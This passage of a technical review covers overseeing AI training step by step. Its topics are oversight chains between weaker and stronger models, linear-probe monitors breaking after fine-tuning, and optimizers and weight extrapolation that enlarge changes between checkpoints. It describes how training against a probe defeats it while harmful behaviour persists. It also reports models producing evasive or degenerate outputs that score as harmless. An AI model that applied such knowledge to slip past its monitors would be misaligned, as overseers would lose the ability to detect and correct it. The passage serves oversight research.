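A gap of 400 points is also large. At that distance, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven, and two checkpoints a thousand steps apart late in pretraining should be much closer. It might seem that small enough steps would make oversight safe, but the formula for the chain shows otherwise. Suppose general ability helps both roles equally, and let a be the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Crossing a general gap Δ in n steps then succeeds with probability

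$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n \,-\, a)/400}}\right)^n$$

With Δ = 400 and a = 800, oversight succeeds 91% of the time in one step, 94% in two, 88% in ten and only 36% in a hundred. Smaller steps make each check easier, but this Guard loses about one contest in a hundred even against an exact equal, so it is likely to lose at least once in a long chain. With no advantage (a = 0), a single step works best, but it succeeds only 9% of the time. Frequent inspection therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer.

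The formula assumes that each check fails independently and that no later check can make up for a miss. Those assumptions probably don't hold for inspections of nearly identical checkpoints. An overseer might catch at step 2,000 a fault it missed at step 1,000, or it might miss the same fault every time for the same reason. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence could either compound errors or reduce them. They tested only single links, and their Houdinis were models prompted to act deceptively, not models made deceptive by training.

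### Weak supervisors and strong students

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, is more encouraging. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that in the 2023 experiments that began this research, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, a score of 75% when trained on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap.

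The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is far wider than any between neighbouring checkpoints, but labelling is easier than inspection. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains this generalization as drawing out what the strong model already knows from pretraining, so the labels mainly have to point at the right task. Some wrong labels do little harm if the strong model generalizes past them. An inspector's mistakes matter more, because the later model may misbehave in the cases the inspector gets wrong. Even for labelling, more supervision can make things worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments in which adding more weak labels eventually wiped out the gain, even across a large capacity gap.

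*Trust Functions* (2026) describes something closer to the chain of trust that incremental oversight needs. A small network uses the weak teacher's internal states to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. The strong student trains only on the labels rated likely to be correct, then becomes the teacher for the next student, and the gains build up from round to round. These gains are in task performance, so each student could get better at the task while picking up a fault that the labels don't cover.

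*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Engels and colleagues studied this family of methods, so there is no production figure to compare with their 400-point gap. Laboratories do examine training in related ways. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models has a section reviewing training data and another on automated monitoring of internal use. Another card, for Claude Mythos Preview, covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. Such work would be incremental oversight if an earlier model did the reviewing, but finding the tolerable gap would also require measuring how often that model was wrong.

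### Probes and AUC

The second kind of overseer depends less on ability than on whether its instruments still fit. The most common instrument is the linear probe. For each input, it takes the activations x at one layer, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and computes a score

$$w \cdot x + b$$

A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to fit a probe's weights w and offset b so that, for example, harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

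Researchers usually grade probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For example, 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests form 10,000 pairs, and a probe with an AUC of 0.9 scores the harmful request higher in 9,000 of them.

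AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, even if the shift stops the alarm from firing. A stable AUC shows that the scores still separate the cases as well as before, but not that the alarm still works at its original threshold.

### Probes after quantization and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test so far of whether probes survive changes to a model. Duan trained probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, for general instructions, refusals and the removal of private information, and three more were the same fine-tunes merged into the model's weights. The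 last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model.

Three of the four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and the fourth was meant to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. With six layers and five probes per layer, there were 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

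| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The median for quantization is a range because Duan reported three groups of methods separately. LoRA and merged LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change to the weights and not from how the developer serves the model.

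The choice of monitor mattered about as much as the kind of update. Across all updates, 57.1% of cells had large drops for the personal information monitor, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusals. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad one such as harm. Some of the fine-tunes also taught the models to handle personal information differently, but that can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal monitor mostly intact.

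Small drops in AUC could accompany larger practical losses. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts, the median share of high-stakes prompts that the probe detected fell by almost 12 percentage points. The second figure is more relevant because an overseer normally has to work at a low false-alarm rate.

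Duan compared kinds of update rather than amounts of training, so the results do not show how many training steps it takes for a probe to stop working. The two models tested were fairly small, and the high-stakes prompts were synthetic. However, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held in both models and under different definitions of a large drop.

### Repairing a stale probe

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information the probes needed, not destroyed it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, the median recovery was 98% of the lost AUC. That takes labelled examples, but a cheaper repair worked too:

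1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one.
2. Fit a map A that turns the updated model's activations into the old model's.
3. Pass new activations through A before giving them to the old probe.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, which is a fairly low bar, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Maps fitted to wrongly paired activations made the results worse, which shows that not just any map would have helped.

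This suits incremental oversight well, because the trainer already has the earlier checkpoint. But all four monitors classify properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, which are the same whichever model reads it. Whether a model is lying depends on the model, so realignment could backfire for a monitor that detects lying. If the earlier checkpoint answered a question honestly and the later one lies about it, a map fitted on that question pulls the later model's activations towards those of an honest answer. Realignment could therefore hide a change in what the model does, as well as correct for a change in how it represents the same thing.

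### When the direction turns and the probe still works

Probes worked almost as well after a heavier kind of training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each base model had two successors, a chat version from its developer and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples produced with its stronger model R1.

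Tsatsos found that training had turned the "safety direction", the line in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, by 17° to 35°. Yet on the main test set, the unchanged probes' AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which wasn't used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

One possible reason is that the score depends on a model's activations x only through w · x, so they can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting the probe. If the classes were round clouds and only the rotation mattered, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the angle predicts in every family. This is consistent with part of the rotation lying in directions the probe ignores, but Tsatsos treats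 the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families.

The probes' alarms degraded more than their AUC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. An overseer that reused both the probe and its threshold would have raised many more false alarms.

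These results seem to conflict with Duan's, since distillation on 800,000 samples should change a model more than a small LoRA correction. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Tsatsos tested only harm, used layers chosen because probes worked well there, and averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token, and the damage occurred mostly in particular combinations of monitor and layer. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

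An earlier, less fully documented run by Tsatsos included models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002 on these models, but the models' activations had barely changed either. Their average cosine similarity with the base model was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos warns that a model that has barely changed cannot test whether a probe survives change, and draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general.

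### Carrying a probe through pretraining

Incremental oversight would apply its tools to successive checkpoints of one training run, not to finished models and their successors. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) applies probes this way to released pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The probes predict whether a checkpoint will answer a given test question correctly, so they measure ability, not safety.

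Linear probes did poorly at this, with an average AUC of 0.58. A small network that reads activations from all the layers did better. When trained on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at step 200,000, it scored 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the last pretraining checkpoint, more than 1.2 million steps later. On Apertus, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.743 at step 2,627,000, while a probe trained at that later step scored 0.786.

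A second design added a LoRA correction to the model's own weights to turn the model into a predictor of its own success. Its AUC fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 on the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the correction being fitted to earlier weights, which further training had changed. The first design kept working on the same model for more than a million steps of pretraining.

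The durable probe may mostly recognize difficult questions. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so such a probe would keep ranking questions well at any checkpoint. Another experiment fits this reading. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, and its actual score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76, but it missed most of the decline, predicting a fall from 0.516 to only 0.456.

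### Training against the probe

In all these tests, the probe's output was not part of the training signal, so training put no specific pressure on the probe. Versions of incremental oversight that penalize a model for what the overseer finds do create that pressure.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes such an experiment. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations, and training pushed those activations towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary. With the probe frozen, all the activations soon scored as harmless, but the model's behaviour did not change, and harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, an updated linear probe raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.63, and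 a group of linear probes raised it to 0.75.

The updated probes had side effects, because a probe does not specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harm almost never refused outright. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one. Others often produced broken text. New probes fitted to the trained models detected harmfulness (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUC 0.98 to 0.99) about as well as before training.

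That leaves open what happened to the original probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this by comparing two ways to use a probe's score in training. One sends gradients through the score, so training can lower it by changing the activations for exactly the same text. The other uses the score only as a reward, which makes low-scoring text more likely.

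When gradients passed through the probe's score, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. Refitting the probe used in training did not prevent this, although a new probe still had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on one model, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. When the same probe's score was used only as a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

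Fel and colleagues also took the reward from a frozen copy of the starting model as it read the later model's answers. Of these experiments, this is the closest to incremental oversight. Harmfulness on a standard set of prompts fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUC of about 0.84 on the trained models, even though the harmfulness direction in one of them had turned by about 50°. But the selected models also refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts. With longer training, the answers turned into useless moralizing passages or repeated refusals, but the frozen model could still read them and gave them low harmfulness scores.

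When a linear probe stops working, training a new one does not always help. In an image classifier, Fel and colleagues repeatedly applied a method that removes the difference between the average activations for two kinds of background. A refitted linear probe then reached an AUC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98, because information about the background remained in the spread of the activations. They propose checking in order whether the original probe still works, whether a new linear probe works, whether a nonlinear probe works, and whether the information is readable at another layer. The last resort is a separate model that examines the inputs or outputs.

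In the same image experiments, penalizing a fixed direction led the network to encode the background along a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps was frequent enough to track this change, but with longer gaps the network began to depend on the background again. The longest gap that training can tolerate depends on the learning rate and on how much the forbidden information would help the network's performance, so anything that speeds up learning shortens it.

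### Why no single distance is safe

Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests still worked after turns of up to 35°, and Fel and colleagues' original probe still worked after about 50°. When gradients ran through the probe, the direction turned by up to 62° and the probe failed. The effect of a movement depends on its direction as well as its size, so these results don't establish a limit between 50° and 62°. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random movement typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w. Training through the probe pushes activations along w, so a movement of the same length can change the score up to 64 times as much.

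KL divergence is no better as a universal measure. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization and fine-tuning changed models' predictions by similar amounts, but in Duan's tests probes nearly always kept working after quantization and often failed after fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. For an overseer that judges outputs, the relevant gap is between its ability and the model's at a particular task. Weak models have produced useful labels for models as far ahead of them as GPT-4 is of GPT-2. But in three of Engels and colleagues' four games, the overseer's estimated chance of success was below 14% against a model 400 Elo points stronger.

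A linear probe refitted on the later checkpoint has the best record of the instruments tested. It recovered most of the performance that Duan's probes lost to fine-tuning, and it still worked after 400 updates of training through a probe. It clearly failed only in the image experiments. But refitting requires examples whose labels still hold for the later model, and there may be none for a fault that the model has just acquired and nobody has noticed.

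## Momentum, lookahead and other faster optimizers

A faster optimizer reaches a given loss in fewer steps. It can do this by moving the weights further at each step, or by reducing the loss more for the same amount of movement. These challenge different parts of the "slow and continuous" assumption.

Longer moves make it harder to meet the condition that the weights change only a little per step. If the oversight interval stays the same, the model's behaviour can also change more between inspections, and the overseer's tools can become more outdated. An overseer that logs weight distance will at least notice longer moves. It is less likely to notice a model learning more per unit of movement, since the weights travel no further than before. That faster learning makes it harder to meet the conditions that behaviour changes little between inspections and that nothing dangerous can both arise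 and become hidden within one interval.

### Momentum and Nesterov's method

Plain gradient descent uses each gradient once. Momentum adds each new gradient g to a running total u, called the buffer, in which older gradients fade by a factor β at every step:

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

Suppose β is 0.9 and the gradient stays the same. The buffer grows from g to 1.9g, then 2.71g, and approaches

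$$\frac{g}{1 - 0.9} = 10g$$

so each step ends up ten times as long as a plain gradient step at the same learning rate. It takes 22 steps to get to nine times. If the gradient instead flips sign at every step, the buffer settles at about 0.53g in size and the weights move roughly half as far as they would without momentum.

Yurii Nesterov's variant, from 1983, counts the newest gradient more heavily. In the form used by Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, the buffer follows the same rule but the weights move by

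$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\beta u_t + g_t)$$

With a steady gradient, the multiplier starts at 1.9 instead of 1 and approaches the same limit of ten, always one step ahead of ordinary momentum.

The factor of ten is fixed and known before training starts, so a trainer who adds momentum to plain gradient descent can divide the learning rate by ten, or inspect every 100 steps instead of every 1,000. The measurements of drift in ordinary training already include momentum, because Adam's running average of the gradient is a form of it.

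Momentum complicates going back to an earlier checkpoint. If a long-steady gradient suddenly vanished, the momentum buffer would still move the weights as far as another 90 steps of plain gradient descent. So when an overseer rejects a checkpoint, the trainer has to restore both the weights and the buffer from the earlier one. A buffer left over from the rejected stretch would push the model in the same direction again.

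### Lookahead

Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, keep two copies of the weights. An ordinary optimizer moves the "fast" copy θ for k steps. The "slow" copy φ then moves a fraction α of the way towards the result, and the fast copy restarts from there:

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,(\theta_{t,k} - \phi_{t-1})$$

With k = 5 and α = 0.5, the values they used for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, five fast steps of 0.02 take a weight from 1.00 to 1.10. The slow weight then moves halfway, to 1.05. The next five fast steps go from 1.05 to 1.15, which brings the slow weight to 1.10. After ten gradient computations, the slow weight has moved 0.10, where the ordinary optimizer alone would have moved it 0.20.

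Lookahead's slow weights always land between the point where the round began and the point that ordinary training reached, so the method does not jump ahead as its name suggests. The paper's subtitle, "k steps forward, 1 step back", describes it better. Any gain in speed comes from damping. When the fast weights swing from side to side, moving only part of the way cancels some of the swing, so the trainer can use a larger learning rate in the inner loop. On ImageNet the gain was modest. Lookahead reached 75.1% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, compared with 74.4% for stochastic gradient descent on the same schedule.

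Lookahead is one of the least harmful of the faster optimizers for incremental oversight. Its slow weights fluctuate less than an ordinary model's would, and the trainer can save every fast checkpoint between slow updates for a binary search.

### DiLoCo and outer optimizers

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), has the same two-level structure but behaves quite differently. It was designed for computing clusters with slow connections between them. Each cluster, or worker, trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps with AdamW, and then sends back the change in its weights. An "outer" optimizer averages these changes, treats the average as a gradient, and updates a shared global copy, which goes back to all the workers for the next round.

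With eight workers and a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than standard training on the same amount of data. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was also slightly better, at 15.02 against 15.30. DiLoCo also sped up training with a single worker, where there is no communication to reduce.

The outer optimizer that worked best was Nesterov's method, with a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9. If the workers' average displacement in the first round is P, the global copy moves by

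$$0.7 \times 1.9\,P = 1.33\,P$$

and so lands a third of the way beyond the point the workers reached. If the displacement stayed the same in every round, the outer step would grow to 7P. That is 3,500 local steps' worth of movement in one go, with checkpoints covering only the first 500. Real training should stay below this limit, since a global copy that has already moved ahead leaves the workers less ground to cover. But the overshoot is real, and it makes outer momentum a mild version of the jump that worried Hubinger's correspondent.

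Overshooting can also amplify small differences. Sharma and colleagues show that under outer momentum the error can shrink on average while its mean square grows without limit, so an analysis of the average alone can wrongly predict stability. Whether more local steps help or hurt depends on the batch size. In a practical test on Pythia models of up to a billion weights, they started two runs from slightly different weights, gave them the same batches, and tracked whether the gap grew. An overseer could use the same test to learn whether a difference too small to notice at one inspection is likely to be much larger by the next.

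### Which copy to inspect

With eight workers, the chain of trust could run through the global copy or any of the eight workers' copies. The global copy is the best choice because every worker restarts from it and the developer eventually releases it. A chain that ran through one worker's copy would miss what the other seven contributed.

But it can be hard to tell from the global copy where a fault came from. Suppose bad data reaches one worker out of eight and moves its weights by a distance d in the same harmful direction each round. Averaging cuts that shift to d/8 in the global copy, so at first it is eight times larger, and easier to see, in the worker's copy. Outer momentum then multiplies the steady shift by up to seven, so the global copy eventually moves up to 0.875d per round, nearly as far as the worker's. It would be sensible to inspect the global copy every round and keep the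 workers' final checkpoints to examine if something looks wrong.

In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured how far the copies drift apart between outer steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on eight workers with DiLoCo's original outer settings and compared each worker's copy with the average of all eight. To compare behaviour, they used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence.

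| Local steps per round | Largest weight distance | Largest JS distance | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 0.21 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 148.1 | 0.26 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 0.27 | 28.17 |

Taking ten times as many local steps tripled the largest weight distance but increased the largest behavioural distance by less than a third. Weight distance would therefore overstate how differently the workers behave after a long round.

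The same experiments included "gossip" variants, in which some of the averaging happens only between pairs of workers, so the copies are never fully synchronized. Just after an outer step in these variants, the copies' weights moved closer together but their outputs moved further apart. The outputs then converged again during local training. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues take this as a sign that the outer update is the main source of short-term instability. The result of an inspection may therefore depend on when in the round it happens. An alarm just after an outer step is worth checking again some local steps later, to tell a passing disturbance from a lasting change.

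Newer versions make it harder to say what "the current model" is. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) at Google split the weights into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, with one fragment due at each step. The eight workers ran at their own speeds without waiting for each other. Each worker's copy therefore combines fragments that it last synchronized at different times, while a separate program holds the global weights. The method matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion weights.

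The shorter rounds help an overseer because each outer step builds on 24 local steps instead of 500. The record-keeping also helps. The system can assemble consistent global checkpoints while the workers keep running, and it logs events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. An overseer could use a replay to recover a training state that nobody had saved.

*AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the timing of synchronization, so an inspection once per round would no longer come after a fixed number of steps. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), workers exchange updates only with a few peers, and Nesterov's method again gave the best results. Because there is no global copy of the model, an overseer would have to average the workers' weights or inspect several workers' weights separately.

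### How Muon equalizes an update

Muon changes the shape of each step. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, and so does the momentum buffer for them. Any matrix M splits into separate directions, each with its own strength:

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top$$

U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the strengths, known as singular values. Muon replaces every strength with roughly 1, which leaves

$$Q \approx U V^\top$$

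If a buffer has three directions with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, the strongest accounts for 99% of the squared length. After Muon's transformation, each accounts for a third. Computing this transformation exactly would be slow for a large matrix, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

One common version then multiplies Q by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the entries of Q are typically 1/64 in size and the multiplier is 0.2 × 64, so a typical weight moves by 0.2η. Adam usually moves weights by a similar amount, so the two can be compared fairly.

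Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, compared AdamW with Muon by pretraining models of 1.2 billion weights. Both optimizers had the same peak learning rate, nominal step size and number of steps, though some other settings differed. After 24 billion tokens, the loss was 2.943 with AdamW and 2.895 with Muon. AdamW's loss after 193 billion tokens was 2.801, and interpolating between its two runs suggests that it would have needed up to twice as much data as Muon to reach 2.895. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, cite a similar earlier estimate that Muon matched AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the computation.

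In pretraining, then, Muon seems to produce more learning per unit of movement. Zhao and colleagues got about three-quarters of Muon's improvement by replacing only a random tenth of AdamW's steps with Muon steps.

Larger updates seem to matter more in reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues trained small models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one comparison, on a half-billion-weight model, Muon reached a success rate of 66% late in training, against 38% for AdamW, but its updates were 3.5 times as large. When they scaled Muon's updates down to about AdamW's size, its success rate fell to 26%. The scaling also changed how the updates were divided among layers, so size may not fully explain the drop. Raising AdamW's learning rate to ten times its usual value did not help it catch up, and its success rate fell to zero.

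### KL drift under Muon and AdamW

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each optimizer changes a model's behaviour during GRPO on math problems. They trained four starting models for 272 steps. Two were their own, one pretrained with each optimizer, and the other two were the public models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They then computed each trained model's KL divergence from its starting model on held-out problems.

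At the same learning rate, AdamW generally produced more drift than Muon. But Muon's best learning rate was two to four times AdamW's, and with each optimizer at its best rate, Muon produced more drift on both Qwen3 models. Final accuracy was about the same. For instance, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 51% to 78% on a standard math test with either optimizer.

The ranking flips because the same learning rate has different effects in the two optimizers. At equal rates, AdamW's steps were 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as Muon's. AdamW also concentrated its changes in a few directions, which probably affects the outputs more for the same amount of movement. Tuning gives Muon a much higher rate, and on the Qwen3 models this more than made up the difference. The table shows the total change to those models, averaged over their weight matrices and relative to the original weights.

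| Model and optimizer | Best learning rate | Weight change | Change in strongest direction | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW | 0.0000014 | 0.07% | 0.22% | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Muon | 0.0000057 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 515 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdamW | 0.0000014 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, Muon | 0.0000040 | 0.27% | 0.14% | 656 |

The stable rank of a weight change is its squared overall length divided by its squared size in its strongest direction, so it roughly counts the directions the change is spread over. Muon moved the weights about three times as far as AdamW but spread that movement over hundreds of directions, and its largest change in any one direction was smaller.

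It's unclear which of these is worse for a probe, and neither study tested probes. AdamW's few strong directions might leave a linear probe's score unchanged or shift it a lot, depending on whether they overlap with the one direction the probe reads. Muon's many weak directions would probably each shift the score a little.

The comparison at tuned rates is usually the relevant one for an overseer, since developers tune their optimizers. The comparison at equal rates applies when a developer switches to Muon and changes nothing else, which would probably reduce drift. At tuned rates, Muon tends to cause more drift, but not always. In all four cases, the optimizer with less drift also did better on average on six unrelated tests. That pattern implies that Muon drifted less than AdamW on the small model that AdamW had pretrained.

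### Fewer checkpoints for the same progress

If checkpoints are saved at a fixed interval of steps, an optimizer that reaches the same ability in half as many steps leaves half as many checkpoints. In one of Ruan and colleagues' comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter model first reached a 75% success rate after 30 updates with Muon, 40 with a tuned AdamW and 65 with AdamW at its default rate. A trainer who saves a checkpoint every five updates would have 6 from the Muon run and 13 from the default AdamW run. With fewer checkpoints, neighbouring ones differ more, so a binary search through them locates a fault less precisely.

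Spacing inspections by progress instead of by steps largely answers this concern for optimizers such as momentum and Muon. They still change the weights one update at a time, so the intermediate models exist and the trainer only has to save them. Saving every second update would give the Muon run 15 checkpoints, more than the slower run had. But the measure of progress may not track what the overseer is worried about. A model's success rate at household tasks could stay the same while its honesty changed.

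Outer optimizers set a firmer limit, because the global copy changes only once per round. If one outer step moves it too far to inspect safely, the trainer has to shorten the rounds or shrink the step. Going from 500 local steps per round to 100 means synchronizing five times as often, but in Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' experiments it also lowered perplexity from 22.67 to 18.65, so a developer with fast enough connections would have reason to do it anyway.

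## Skipping training steps by extrapolating weights

Momentum, Muon and outer optimizers change how far a model moves for each gradient, while weight extrapolation skips some of the gradients. The trainer saves checkpoints, works out which way the weights are heading, and moves them further that way without using more data. This is close to the "jump directly there" that Hubinger's correspondent imagined in 2019.

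Given the weights at steps t₀ and t₁, the simplest prediction for a later step T is

$$\hat\theta_T = \theta_{t_0} + \frac{T - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(\theta_{t_1} - \theta_{t_0})$$

If a weight rises from 0.0200 at step 0 to 0.0203 at step 100, the formula gives 0.0215 for step 500. This calculation replaces the last 400 training steps and takes almost no compute.

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies weight extrapolation to preference tuning. Its method, ExPO, takes the weights before tuning (θ₀) and after it (θ₁) and returns θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀). ExPO improved all twelve public chat models tested, as judged by GPT-4, and helped most when tuning had stopped early. A model tuned on 20% of the preference data had a length-corrected win rate of 12.9% against a GPT-4 baseline. Extrapolation raised this to 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for tuning on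 all the data. But ExPO extends every change made by tuning, including unwanted changes such as padded answers.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaRL, which does something similar for reinforcement learning. AlphaRL takes the change in each weight matrix since the start of training and keeps only the strongest of the directions that Muon would equalize. It then fits the relationship between that part of the change and accuracy across the early checkpoints, and uses the fit to calculate the change that should go with a fully trained model's accuracy. After 40% of training, AlphaRL reached 95% to 100% of the full run's average score with three algorithms. After 10%, it reached about 85%. The accuracy target is set relative to the finished model, so a trainer who skipped the rest of the run would have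 to guess it.

### RELEX step by step

Two checkpoints give a noisy estimate of where training is going. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, instead use every checkpoint from an observation window at the start of RLVR. Their method, RELEX, handles each tensor (one table of weights) separately:

1. Subtract the starting weights from each checkpoint in the window. This gives one long list of changes for each step.
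2. Find the single direction v that accounts for as much of those changes as possible.
3. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, and call that distance c.
4. Fit a straight line, c = at + b, to the distances.
5. Extend the line to the target step T and set the weights to θ₀ + (aT + b)v.

Suppose a tensor has moved 1.0 units along its main direction by step 25, 2.1 by step 50 and 2.9 by step 75. The best-fitting line starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.038 per step, so the predicted movement by step 500 is 19.1 units. RELEX discards any sideways movement as noise.

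AlphaRL and RELEX both rely on a "rank-1" part of the change in weights, but the term refers to something different in each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, AlphaRL's part is a matrix that about 8,200 numbers can describe. RELEX's part is a direction with a separate entry for each of the 16.8 million weights, so RELEX assumes only that the weights keep changing in the same proportions, however complicated the pattern.

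Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on math problems with GRPO for 500 steps. RELEX predicted the final weights using 15% of the training compute for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. On the MATH benchmark, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 71.6% with the predicted weights and 71.5% with the fully trained ones. The scores were 85.6% and 85.5% for the 4-billion-weight model, and 87.4% and 88.5% for the 8-billion-weight model.

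Predictions beyond step 500 were much less reliable. The table shows MATH scores, in percent, for the shortest and longest windows Wei and colleagues tried.

| Model | Before RLVR | After 500 real steps | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
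| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

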